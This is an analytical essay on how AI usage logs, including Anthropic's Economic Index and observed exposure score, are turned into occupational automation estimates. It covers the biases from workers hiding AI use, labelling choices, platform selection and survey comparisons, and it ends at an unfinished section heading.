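Other workers conceal what they do with AI. There are many survey figures on this, but they are of poor quality. *Dream machine* (2026), which is about the creative industries, reports that 45 to 52 percent of employees have used AI at work without telling their boss, but it takes the range from a web page of collected statistics and a news article. Glean, which sells AI software to employers, reports that 36 percent of the people who say AI has improved both their productivity and the quality of their work hide how much it helps them. Fear is part of the reason, but many of them are working around an official system that they find too slow or too narrow, and 54 percent use unapproved tools or break the rules on approved ones. Their employers' logs would miss some of the most effective uses of AI at work.

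Interviews give a better idea of workers' motives. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analyzed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic conducted using an AI interviewer. Of the accounts that mentioned the effort behind a piece of work, 82 percent involved creating or allowing a false impression of that effort, and under 6 percent involved resisting one. Many of these people would call it efficiency, but some hid things deliberately, mostly from their managers. One software developer said that team members shared their AI methods freely with each other and hid them completely from management. When AI cut one assignment to 16 minutes, the developer kept quiet and took the rest of the day off.

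Another interviewee, the owner of a small handyman business, realized that a graphic designer was using AI for everything. The owner began writing instructions to her as if prompting the AI directly, and remarked that it would be better to "skip the middleman". This client had not dismissed her, or even raised the matter, but had inferred from her heavy use of AI that it could replace her. That inference explains why a worker might prefer not to be found out.

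People recruited online to talk to a chatbot may not resemble the workforce, and they were describing their own behavior. For an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. He told them that an evaluator's judgment would decide who was invited back at double the pay. Some were told that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others that the evaluator would also see how often they changed their answer to match the AI's.

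Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent for those whose switching was visible. The visible group's accuracy was also lower, at 76.4 percent against 79.1 percent, so they gave up correct answers, and potentially money, to look less dependent. Telling them that the evaluator already knew of their good track record made no difference. Their worry had some basis, because when Almog later had returning workers rate one another, they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Image sorting is a narrow task, and the workers were strangers to the employer, but the experiment isolates the effect of being watched, which surveys can't do.

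### The ratchet effect

The developer's long weekend fits an older idea from economics, the ratchet effect, rather than embarrassment. If an employer turns this month's good performance into next month's target, workers do better to hold back. In the standard example, a factory pays by the piece and cuts the rate once people speed up, so they learn to keep their pace down.

A clerk who once needed 30 minutes to handle a billing complaint might need only 10 with AI, so she could handle 48 in an eight-hour day instead of 16. If she does, her manager may make 48 the target at the same pay, or notice that one clerk could replace three. If she handles only 20, she still beats her old figure by a quarter, looks like a good employee, and has more than four and a half hours of the day to herself. Her manager, dividing the day by 20, would calculate that each complaint takes 24 minutes and conclude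 that AI saves six minutes per complaint, when it actually saves 20.

Some evidence supports this fear. Huang and colleagues report that companies with generous AI allowances raise their output expectations to match AI spending, and that many workers have ended up working longer hours. One worker interviewed by Van Nuenen and colleagues edits AI-written reports before sending them and adds the occasional grammatical error, partly because if you seem perfect "people start expecting certain standards from you".

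The ratchet effect matters more for predicting automation than ordinary carelessness in the logs would. Workers gain most from hiding AI use on the tasks where it saves the most time, and those are the tasks an employer would look at first. Workers who pad the log fill it with work that is easy to invent. If both happen at the same company, its log will overstate trivial tasks and understate the ones closest to automation, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't help. No study has measured concealment task by task, so this is only an inference from workers' incentives.

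### What a careful employer could still learn

An employer can get around the padding by ignoring volume. Shopify renamed its early token leaderboard a usage dashboard so that people would stop competing, and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are doing. He told Gergely that looking at whose tokens cost the most per token was more useful than looking at who used the most, because the developers with expensive tokens turned out to be doing deeper work. Asking people takes little effort and makes padding embarrassing.

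Output per task is harder to fake than token use. The support desk already records how many complaints each clerk closes and how many customers come back unhappy, and neither number rises when a clerk sends a chatbot unrelated requests. Employers can use output figures to catch workers who pretend to use AI, but not workers who hide their use, as the clerk with 20 complaints a day shows.

Correction rates are the most direct evidence of whether the employer could do without the worker's check, but workers may change how much they correct when they know they are being judged on it. In Almog's experiment, an evaluator in effect saw workers' correction rates, and workers responded by accepting fewer of the AI's answers, including correct ones. If a manager ranked clerks by how little they edited, the clerks would soon edit more, and the manager would conclude that the tool needs more supervision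 than it does. To avoid this, the employer would have to measure corrections in a sample of answers with no names attached, or run a test in which a second person grades the AI's unedited drafts.

All of this works better if staff believe that honesty won't hurt them. Meta's promise about performance reviews shows what can go wrong. It left out the outcome people feared, and it depended on the company keeping the data private, which the company failed to do. Workers also have little reason to trust employers by default. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), a researcher at Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, says that some employers rank and score staff without clearly telling them.

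A better promise would be that, for a fixed period, the company won't use the data to raise anyone's quota or cut anyone's position, and managers will see only team totals. The clerk could then handle 48 complaints without risking a higher quota or their job. This promise costs the employer money, because it can't act on some of the most profitable things it learns, and the more savings the data show, the more tempted it will be to break the promise. Staff can work that out, so a company with a history of keeping its word will probably get better data than one that announces the policy the week before a reorganization.

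## How usage logs become a score for each occupation

An employer's log may be padded or incomplete, but the employer knows who wrote each prompt. An AI company has far more conversations but no job titles for the people who wrote them. If the support clerk asks Claude to draft a refund letter, Anthropic has to work out from the text alone that this is something support clerks do. Anthropic does this in several steps for its series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index, and the observed exposure score adds a formula at the end. Every step involved a choice, and some of those choices change the result a lot.

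### From a conversation to a task

The first step is to sample the logs. Handa and colleagues, who began the series in early 2025, used one million conversations on the chat website Claude.ai from December 2024 and January 2025. They included only free and Pro accounts, so business customers were missing. Later reports added API traffic. According to Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, the release for one week of August 2025 has about 1.9 million requests, split almost evenly between chat and the API.

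Until June 2026, every report used a seven-day sample, so the results depended on which week was chosen. Coursework fell from 19 percent of chat conversations in November 2025 to 12 percent in February 2026, partly because students were on winter break, according to Anthropic. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously.

The second step is to match each conversation to an O*NET task. Claude does this through Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, without anyone reading the conversations. Because the O*NET list is so long, Clio arranges the tasks in a tree, and Claude works down the branches to the task that fits best. The clerk's refund letter would probably be matched to resolving billing complaints.

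Many conversations fit several tasks or none. Handa and colleagues say they got very similar results when they allowed more than one task per conversation. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), outside researchers Somerstep, Guha and colleagues used a different method to match public chat logs to tasks, allowing up to three tasks per work-related chat. About 15 percent of the chats matched no task, and 62 percent of the rest matched three.

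A match shows the kind of work but not who is doing it. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from somebody on a diet, so Claude also labels each conversation as work, personal or coursework. Personal use and coursework made up 54 percent of chat conversations in both November 2025 and February 2026, so at most 46 percent were for work. Even with this label, a café owner who asks for help with a lease for work may be counted toward a lawyer's tasks.

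Finally, Claude labels the way the person was working, using five categories:

- Directive: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, as in "translate this document".
- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and then asks for small changes, for example that an edited email be more casual.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude refine a piece of work together over several turns.
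- Learning: the user asks Claude to explain something.
- Validation: the user asks Claude to check or critique work the user has done.

Anthropic counts directive conversations and feedback loops as automated use and the other three types as augmentative. The labels are based only on the transcript, so if the clerk rewrites a refund letter in her email program, the conversation still looks directive.

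### The formula

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned these labels into a score, using usage data from August and November 2025. Steele and Cruz restate the formula from the paper's appendix. A task scores zero if it fails either of two tests:

1. Feasibility. Eloundou and colleagues rated a task 1 if a language model alone passed their time-saving test, 0.5 if it needed extra software, and 0 otherwise. Tasks with a rating of 0 fail. That removes about 44 percent of all tasks before anyone looks at the logs.
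2. Usage. The task needs at least 100 queries in the data, or 0.0025 percent of Claude's traffic, which implies a pool of about four million.

A task that passes both tests gets a score between 0.5 and 1:

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated share of the task's use)

A task that people only delegate to Claude scores 1, and one they only do together with Claude scores 0.5. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

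Suppose an office assistant spends the week on four tasks:

| Task | Share of the week | Could a model speed it up? | Use in the logs | Task score | Adds to the job's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing up paper forms | 40% | Yes | All automated | 1 | 0.40 |
| Drafting letters | 30% | Yes | All augmentative | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Matching invoices to orders | 20% | Yes | Fewer than 100 queries | 0 | 0 |
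| Sorting the mail | 10% | No | None | 0 | 0 |

The job's observed exposure is 0.55. Its theoretical exposure would be 0.90 if a model alone could speed up the forms, letters and invoices.

Anthropic assigned 0.5 to any task that people do together with Claude, without observing how much of a letter, for example, Claude writes. The office assistant's score of 55 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI now does 55 percent of the assistant's work, although Steele and Cruz come close to saying so when they describe a task's score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling. The score also doesn't show how many office assistants use Claude, since a hundred queries could come from a handful of them. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, reanalyzed the published task scores and warns against reading them as shares of workers or of working time. She also notes that the measure is "not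 simply observed adoption", because it combines usage with feasibility ratings and with weights for how people work.

Once a task reaches the threshold, further use doesn't increase its credit. Fixing errors in software accounted for 6 percent of all Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, but it gets no more credit than a task with 101 queries and an equal share of automated use. Just below the threshold, though, one more query can raise an occupation's score sharply. If invoice matching went from 99 queries to 100, the assistant's score would rise from 0.55 to at least 0.65, and to 0.75 if all the use were automated.

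A score that followed volume would mostly show how much programmers use Claude, and the kind of padding that quotas produce would easily inflate it. This design helps avoid those problems, but it also means that high observed exposure is not the same as heavy use, although people often treat them as interchangeable. An occupation can score high because people have used Claude a little for nearly all of its tasks.

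The formula also doesn't account for whether the answers were any good. A hundred failed attempts put a task over the threshold just as a hundred successes would. Anthropic addressed this separately in its January 2026 report, which weighted each occupation's covered tasks by how often Claude succeeded at them and by their importance to the job. Data entry keyers and database architects still scored high. Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer. Claude judged success itself from the transcripts, so these rates also leave out what happens after the chat ends.

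Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that several parts of their method are arbitrary, including how much more automated use should count than augmentative use, and say that occupations keep almost the same rank under many alternatives. This supports the order of the list but not the size of the scores, since halving every score would leave the ranks unchanged. Part of the agreement also comes from occupations that score zero, because changing the half weight given to augmentative use can't raise their scores. Jadhav and Danve (2026) report in *The AI Skills Shift* that the median score across 756 occupations is zero.

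Time weighting seems to be one of the less important choices. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) computes theoretical exposure with tasks weighted by estimated time and, for comparison, by whether O*NET lists them as core or supplemental to the job. The list of the 25 most exposed occupations changes, but scores near the top move only a little. Telemarketers drop from 0.90 to 0.86, and payroll clerks rise from 0.88 to 0.90. The weights matter more for a single employer, which can find out how its own office assistants spend the week. If the four tasks above took equal time, the office assistant would score 0.375.

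### The scores, and the gap to theoretical exposure

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives, the support clerk's occupation, are second at 70 percent because their main tasks increasingly appear in Anthropic's API traffic. Data entry keyers score 67 percent, just ahead of medical records specialists and market research analysts.

Only 67 of the 756 occupations score above 0.30. About 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders. Yu compared the scores with working conditions such as noise, hazards, repetition and lack of discretion. The average score was 0.205 in the quarter of occupations with the mildest conditions and 0.012 in the quarter with the harshest.

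Observed exposure averages 33 percent across all computing and mathematical occupations, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94 percent. Programmers are far above that average at 75 percent, so the rest of the field must average less than 33 percent. One likely reason programmers score higher is that their O*NET task list is mostly about writing and correcting code, while the lists for neighboring occupations include more planning and consulting tasks, even if people in those occupations use the same coding agent all day.

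Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed exposure to grow toward theoretical exposure as models improve and adoption spreads. But the formula itself creates some of the gap between 33 and 94 percent. If people used Claude for every feasible computing task, but always to augment their work, the score would reach only about half.

The feasibility ratings also date from early 2023, when Eloundou and colleagues assumed that a model could take in at most 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events. Models can now work on their own for hours, using files and software. The ratings' age can only make a job look safer than it is, because a task that models have learned to do since then still scores zero if it was rated 0, however often people delegate it. Only about 3 percent of Claude usage was on tasks rated 0, but the data end in November 2025. Massenkoff and McCrory name the ratings as something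 to update.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) offers an alternative that researchers can re-run as models change. It uses AI models to rate whether current AI could halve the time each task takes, then adjusts those ratings with Anthropic's usage data. Newer ratings would fix the gate, but the new index still needs a weight for tasks that depend on extra software or vision, which the paper describes as "not an empirical quantity".

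The observed scores have some outside support. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projection for an occupation is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 additional points of observed exposure. Theoretical exposure alone has no such relationship. But this compares one forecast with another, which is a weaker test than comparing the scores with actual unemployment and hiring. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves say that the government's past projections added little beyond extending existing trends.

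### How much depends on the labels

The office assistant's score can change with Claude's labels even if the work stays the same. If Claude labels the form-typing as augmentative instead of automated, the score falls from 0.55 to 0.35. If it keeps the form-typing as automated and also labels the letter-drafting as automated, the score rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

Anthropic has published the split between automated and augmentative use since its first report. The first figures were 43 percent automated and 57 percent augmentative. Later reports give 41 and 56 for the same period, probably because they leave a few percent of conversations unclassified. The series has not moved steadily:

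| Period | Chat: automated | Chat: augmentative | Chat: directive only | API: automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | Not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | Still the majority |
| February 2026 | Not stated | 53% | Not stated | Sharply lower |

The August 2025 figures got a lot of attention because automated use had overtaken augmentative use in chat for the first time. Three months later it had fallen behind again. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still thinks the underlying trend is toward automation and that the August figure exaggerated its speed. That trend is hard to see in chat, since the February figure for augmentative use, reported by PPC Land, is only three points below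 where the series started.

Chat also accounts for a shrinking share of AI use, as coding tasks move to the API and to Claude Code, where people delegate more. A 2025 analysis of 500,000 coding interactions, reposted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, classified 79 percent of Claude Code conversations as automated, compared with 49 percent on Claude.ai. If the most delegated work leaves chat, the remaining conversations will look more collaborative even when nobody has changed how they work.

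That should have pushed the API's automated share up, yet it dropped sharply in February 2026. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. One possible cause is Claude Code, which by then made up a large share of the API sample and which splits a coding job into many small requests, each labeled separately. A request from the middle of a job may not look like someone handing over a whole task. The cause isn't clear from Anthropic's report.

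Researchers can calculate different automated shares from the same data. Steele and Cruz used Anthropic's August 2025 release and got about 40 percent for chat and 70 percent for the API, while Anthropic reported 49 and 77 percent. Steele and Cruz counted unclassified requests as augmentative, but these were only about 4 percent of chat conversations, so that explains little of the difference for chat.

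The classification of feedback loops matters most. They account for 14, 10 and 13 percent of chat conversations, calculated by subtracting directive use from automated use in the table. If Anthropic had counted them as augmentative, automated use in August 2025 would have been 39 percent and augmentative use 57 percent, and automated use would never have exceeded augmentative use.

Jadhav and Danve count feedback loops as augmentation. Using Anthropic's published data on 3,364 tasks, they find that 79 percent of use is augmentative and 21 percent automated, and they present this as a challenge to the idea of AI as a "job killer". Feedback loops make up 32.5 percent of their total, so under Anthropic's rule, which counts them as automation, 54 percent of the same use would be automated. Jadhav and Danve also say Anthropic found that augmentative use outweighs automated use by about four to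 one, but Handa and colleagues found 57 percent to 43 percent, which is closer to four to three.

Feedback loops can reasonably be counted as automation, along with directive use, or left out. Claude does nearly all the producing in a feedback loop, and the user may write only a single sentence, so it is reasonable to say the user has delegated the task. But the user wrote that sentence after reading the first answer and finding it unsatisfactory. An employer that wants to know whether it can do without a clerk needs to know whether she is still reading the answers, and a feedback loop is evidence that she is. Directive use is the better indicator for that question, although she may be making her corrections somewhere else. Anthropic publishes all five categories for individual tasks, so anyone using the data can regroup them.

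Automated use also has less to do with difficulty than its name suggests, so observed exposure can give full weight to work that has needed little judgment for years. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic had a model rate how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations and calculations scored among the lowest, because the request largely determines the answer. Building apps, websites and presentations scored among the highest. Yet "translate this document" is Anthropic's standard example of directive use, which gets full weight in observed exposure, while an app that a user and Claude develop together over many turns gets half.

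Autonomy also varies by product, averaging 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet model.

### Why tokens don't get around the problem

Ranking jobs by token use can mislead, though an employer might prefer it because tokens need no labels. In the same June report, Anthropic sorted work conversations into thirds by the typical wage of the occupation that does the task. A typical conversation in the highest-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the lowest-paid third. Most of the difference comes from users taking 1.53 times as many turns and Claude writing 1.34 times as much per turn, which multiply to about 2.05.

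So in better-paid work, higher token use went along with more involvement by the user. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI helping people than replacing them. An employer that took high token use as a sign of coming automation would rank the highest-paid jobs as the most likely to be automated, even though people contributed the most to those conversations.

Token use also depends on the type of output. Conversations that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Across types of output, token use rises with Claude's autonomy (a correlation of 0.68). People doing higher-wage work ask for more of the outputs that use many tokens, which accounts for about 44 percent of the link between wages and token use.

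High token use can therefore mean that a person argued with Claude for an hour about a tax question, or typed one sentence and got a website. A token total adds these cases together, but observed exposure would at least try to separate them, giving half weight to the tax question and full weight to the website.

The wage comparison is limited because it covers only chat and Cowork, where people tend to stay involved, and leaves out Claude Code. Anthropic also inferred wages from the task, not the user, so a shop owner drafting a marketing plan counts as a marketing manager. Taking more turns doesn't prove that a user contributed more, since some turns may be complaints about a bad answer.

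### Other scores built from usage

Tomlinson and colleagues built a measure from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI data to study how people use ChatGPT. Somerstep and colleagues point out that both matched chats to broader activities than Anthropic did. O*NET groups its tasks into 332 intermediate work activities and then into 41 general ones, such as "getting information". Public ChatGPT data are available only for the 41 general activities.

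Broad activities make it hard to tell jobs apart, because almost every job involves getting information. Steele and Cruz, who built their own score from both companies' data, show this effect. Their scores range from 5 to 62 percent across occupations with Claude data alone, but only from 27 to 40 percent with ChatGPT data alone. Making decisions and interpreting information also rank very high in the ChatGPT data, while teaching and advising do in the Claude data, so a score built on either one partly reflects what people use that product for.

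Steele and Cruz's combined score comes closest to a formula for the argument that heavy use predicts automation. They sorted tasks by the number of Claude queries and assumed that AI could do 80 percent of the most heavily used ones, 70 percent of the next group, and progressively less of the groups below. They assigned 5 percent to tasks with no queries, which made up 85 percent of the total. They then lowered the figure to 40 percent for 223 heavily used tasks in which augmentative use strongly outweighed automated use, mostly in teaching, counseling and scholarly writing. They applied a similar but lower scale to ChatGPT's activities and averaged the two.

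This method has the advantage of not depending on ratings from 2023. Its weakness is that nobody tested whether AI can do 80 percent of the most popular tasks. Steele and Cruz assume it can because the tasks are popular, so the score isn't evidence that popular tasks are the ones AI can take over. The numbers they chose also determine how high the scores are. Their scores average 23.6 percent and never fall below 15.8, while Massenkoff and McCrory's average 8 percent and start at zero.

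Public chat logs let outsiders check the companies' work. Somerstep and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They kept about 790,000 English chats that seemed related to work and matched them to O*NET tasks. Like Handa and colleagues, they found a lot of use in programming, business and the arts, and little in legal work. But they found more use in the arts than in computing, while Anthropic found the opposite.

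They also found much shallower use, with only 0.4 percent of occupations showing AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4 percent in Handa and colleagues' data. Some of the difference may come from the smaller number of chats, although Somerstep and colleagues lowered the threshold to compensate. WildChat's users and its often older models also differ from Anthropic's. The broad pattern of which fields use AI seems fairly consistent across products, but the share of an occupation's tasks that show AI use depends heavily on which logs and cutoff a researcher uses.

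No one can say which of these scores is right, because there are no correct answers to compare them with. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* argues that there are none even for theoretical exposure, which depends on how one defines tasks, how much time AI must save, and how the workplace is organized. *Who Counts as Exposed?* anchors its ratings to usage but does not treat usage as the truth, since low use may also reflect slow adoption or the use of other products.

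## Whose work the usage logs leave out

Every score built from usage data describes the users of a particular AI product, who are not a representative sample of the workforce. In a May 2026 paper, Yin and Ogut measured how much this distortion, which they call platform selection, changes economists' estimates from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot data.

They start with a ratio, an occupation's share of a product's conversations divided by its share of employment. At a ratio of 1, the occupation turns up in the logs as often as its size would suggest. Computing occupations produce 32.3 percent of conversations in Claude's consumer app but have only 3.4 percent of American jobs, so their ratio is about 9.5. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and produce 0.7 percent of conversations, a ratio of 0.08. These are the ratios for February 2026:

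| Occupations | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude chats | Chat ratio | Share of Claude API traffic | API ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Teaching and library work | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Sales | 8.7% | 4.9% | 0.6 | 4.1% | 0.5 |
| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

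### Why more data doesn't help

Collecting more Claude conversations reduces random error, but it doesn't add people who don't use Claude. Counting customers in a bicycle shop to find out how many people in town cycle has the same problem. Another year of counting would give a more precise figure for the shop, but it would still miss every cyclist who never goes there.

In Yin and Ogut's model, a product's score for an occupation has three parts:

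measured exposure = (representation ratio × true exposure) + task selection + random noise

Task selection is the difference between the tasks people bring to the product and the tasks that make up their working week. Suppose AI could do half the work in both computing and food preparation. Without the last two terms, computing would score 4.75 and food preparation 0.04 in Claude's chat data. More conversations would reduce the noise but would not change either score.

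The error also tends to grow with true exposure, the quantity researchers want to measure, because the occupations that use Claude most are mostly ones where language models are useful. Random noise in a score usually pulls an estimated effect toward zero, so researchers know the likely direction of the mistake, but platform selection can make the estimate too small or too large. Noise aside, the estimate equals the true effect divided by the number of points the product's score rises for each one-point rise in true exposure. If the score rises 2 points, the estimate is half the true effect, and if it rises 0.5 points, the estimate is twice the true effect.

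The ratios also change over time. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking based on Claude chats. Yin and Ogut attribute most of this to changes in who used Claude, especially after the launch of Claude Code. But a new model also came out in that period, so they can't fully separate the two causes.

### Changing only the source of the data

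To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut ran one analysis many times with different usage data. They used difference-in-differences on 13.1 million yearly records of American workers from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with higher exposure scores. The scores came from Claude's chat app at different dates, Claude's API and Microsoft Copilot. The method and control variables stayed the same, but the number of usable records varied because some scores cover fewer occupations.

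Higher exposure went with lower employment each time, but the largest effect was 1.9 times the smallest. For each standard deviation of exposure (roughly the typical gap between an occupation's score and the average), employment fell by between 0.116 and 0.222 percentage points. Both extremes came from data on Claude's chat app, the smaller from December 2024 and the larger from February 2026.

Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure score using two kinds of data from the same company, first only consumer data from Claude chats and then only enterprise data from API traffic. In all three releases they compared, exposure was linked to lower employment in the chat version and to higher employment in the API version.

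None of the API estimates is distinguishable from zero. When Yin and Ogut dropped the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, all three chat estimates turned positive and two of the API estimates turned negative. Dropping those years also cut the estimated fall in employment for the original score from 0.139 points to 0.003. These regressions are poor evidence about what AI has done to employment, but they show that the estimates depend heavily on which usage data is used.

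### Reweighting to the workforce

Since both shares are public, Yin and Ogut can correct for the uneven representation of occupations in the logs by dividing each occupation's score by its representation ratio. This correction shrank the estimated effect on employment by 93 percent, to almost zero, for Massenkoff and McCrory's score. It shrank the estimate by 42 percent for the score based on Copilot, whose users resemble the overall workforce more closely.

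They did the same for the association between observed exposure and the government's job projections. Each additional standard deviation of exposure went with projected ten-year employment growth that was 0.70 percentage points lower before reweighting and 0.38 points lower after.

Reweighting can't correct for which tasks people bring to the product. If the accountants who use Claude mostly ask it about spreadsheets, the logs will contain little about tax planning, however much weight accountants get. Yin and Ogut therefore have to assume that task selection distorts the estimate in the same direction as platform selection. They think this is plausible because early adopters probably look for the biggest benefits both when deciding whether to use AI and when choosing tasks for it. But they acknowledge that nobody can check this without data on how users and nonusers spend their time.

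From this assumption they conclude that the true association lies between 0.38 and 0.70 points, which doesn't obviously follow. If both distortions make the estimate too large, removing one leaves a figure that is still too large, and the true association would be below 0.38. It would lie between the two figures only if task selection made the estimate too small.

The correction may also be too strong for this score. Massenkoff and McCrory give a task no extra credit once it passes 100 queries, so overrepresenting programmers ninefold doesn't raise their score ninefold. Dividing the programmers' 75 percent by 9.5 would leave about 8 percent, which looks far too low for an occupation that uses AI so much. Reweighting can't raise the scores of occupations at zero, such as cooks, because zero divided by any ratio is still zero.

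The 0.38 figure is therefore more useful as evidence that the original association is fragile than as an estimate of its true size. The correction also changes which jobs look most exposed. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries were near the top before it, and customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers were at the top after it, partly because these last three occupations employ a lot of people.

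### Work that has left the record

Suppose a support desk has 100 clerks, most of whom use AI to draft answers to billing complaints. The company then installs software that answers the complaints itself. Forty clerks leave, and the rest handle unusual complaints by phone. The clerks' usage log would show AI use on billing complaints rising for a year and then stopping. Someone who looked only at the latest month would see no AI use on the task and might wrongly conclude that AI does it poorly.

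Yin and Ogut infer from this kind of gap that usage logs capture how AI helps its current users more directly than how it replaces workers across the workforce. Low use can mean that AI doesn't suit the work, that workers have no access to it, or that the work has already been automated. Yin and Ogut did not follow any displaced workers, so their inference rests on how logs are produced, and they did not measure how many people the logs leave out.

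Some of the missing work appears in Anthropic's API data. Office and administrative work makes up 9.4 percent of Claude chats but 17.6 percent of API traffic. An economist who relied on chats would therefore miss much of the clerical work that companies have built into their own software.

An employer can make the same mistake with its own records. When the help desk program sends a complaint to an AI model, the request is logged under the program's account, not the clerk's. A dashboard of AI use per employee would show little use by the clerk, even though AI may be answering most of the complaints that used to reach her. If the program's supplier pays for the AI model, the employer may have no record of the tokens used.

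### Teams that look safe

The representation ratio can also be calculated inside one company. Suppose a company of 1,000 people buys AI licences for its 100 engineers but not for its 400 claims and support staff. If the engineers use 70 percent of the company's tokens, their ratio is 7, while the support staff's is zero. A manager who used these ratios to predict which jobs will be automated would rank support last, but the ranking would mostly reflect who got a licence.

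Company logs also miss work that employees do through personal AI accounts. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* relays a news report that nearly half of American employees use banned AI tools at work. The figure is second-hand, but even a much smaller share would leave large gaps in company logs.

Usage logs also miss work done with another company's product. *Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure* (Coverdale, 2026) reports a UK representation ratio of 4.83 for computing but well below 1 for legal work, which ranked first on theoretical exposure. Coverdale suggests that UK lawyers may be using Microsoft Copilot, which Claude's logs would not include, although caution about regulation and professional habit could also explain the gap. An employer whose legal team uses Copilot while everyone else uses Claude would likewise see little legal use if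 it checked only the Claude dashboard.

Unlike an economist, an employer can find out who had access. It can exclude teams without licences, whose lack of use provides no evidence about their work. It can also add up use across suppliers and match each API account to the process it serves. If a team has had a good tool for a year and barely uses it, that is some evidence about the team's work.

### Whether usage is still the best evidence

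Defenders of usage data can accept all of this and still argue that the alternatives are worse. Logs record what people did rather than what they remember, and cover far more tasks than any survey. Yin and Ogut agree that logs are informative about how active users work, and recommend reporting reweighted results alongside the originals.

Some occupations are also overrepresented in the logs partly because their workers do use AI more. In survey data from late 2024, which Yin and Ogut also use, about 55 percent of computing workers and 10 percent of food preparation workers had used AI at work, a gap of less than sixfold. The average computing worker has about 120 times as many Claude chats as the average food preparation worker. This gap is larger partly because programmers who use AI use it much more, and partly because they favor Claude, which only 12 percent of people who used AI at work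 named among their tools, compared with 73 percent for ChatGPT. Reweighting removes the real difference in use along with the logs' exaggeration of it.

The main alternative to usage logs is to survey workers, including those who don't use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) survey about 5,000 American adults each quarter. They identify each worker's occupation, list that occupation's ten most important activities from O*NET, and ask which ones the worker does and which ones AI regularly helps with. This gives the share of all people doing a task who use AI for it, which usage logs can't provide. In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

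The survey's results match the companies' usage logs poorly. Across 332 kinds of work activity, the correlation between each activity's share of AI use in the survey and its share in a company's data was 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The companies' data were also poorly correlated with one another, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38.

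The software sorting the chats doesn't know the user's job, so it can match a message to a task from a different occupation. It classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages as editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. In most jobs, editing is part of a larger task such as preparing a report. This error is separate from platform selection, and reweighting occupations doesn't remove it.

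The survey also suggests that heavy use depends a lot on the individual. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI. The task explains about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the person together explain 44 percent. If two clerks do the same job and only one uses AI, the difference can't come from how easily software could do that job.

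Surveys have their own weaknesses. Bick and colleagues recruit from a paid online panel, although they check it against government data. Respondents may misremember or not realize that a feature in their software uses AI, and the lists of ten activities leave out part of each job. More representative surveys can also be slower. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with a random sample of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that 12 percent used generative AI for work. The interviews took place mostly in the first half of 2024, so the figure was about two years old when the paper came out.

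Still, measuring AI use with a survey can reverse the conclusion. When Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with the share of workers who reported using AI, projected employment growth was 1.67 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of use, instead of 0.70 points lower. This estimate covers only 270 occupations, some with as few as five respondents, and it concerns projected growth, not actual growth. But anyone who takes the original association as a sign that AI use predicts job losses would have to explain why it reverses when workers are surveyed.

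Customer service representatives have some of the highest observed exposure of any occupation, largely because of API traffic. But in Bick and colleagues' survey, only 30 percent of them use generative AI at work, about half of what their theoretical exposure would predict. Both findings could be right if companies' software is handling customer queries while most representatives work without AI. In that case, neither the survey nor the representatives' own usage logs would show the automation.

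Neither source follows people who have left work, because Bick and colleagues ask about tasks only if the respondent has a job. An employer has better evidence on this than most economists, because it has the staff list from before the software arrived and can look up what happened to each position.

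## Why heavily used AI can leave a job in place

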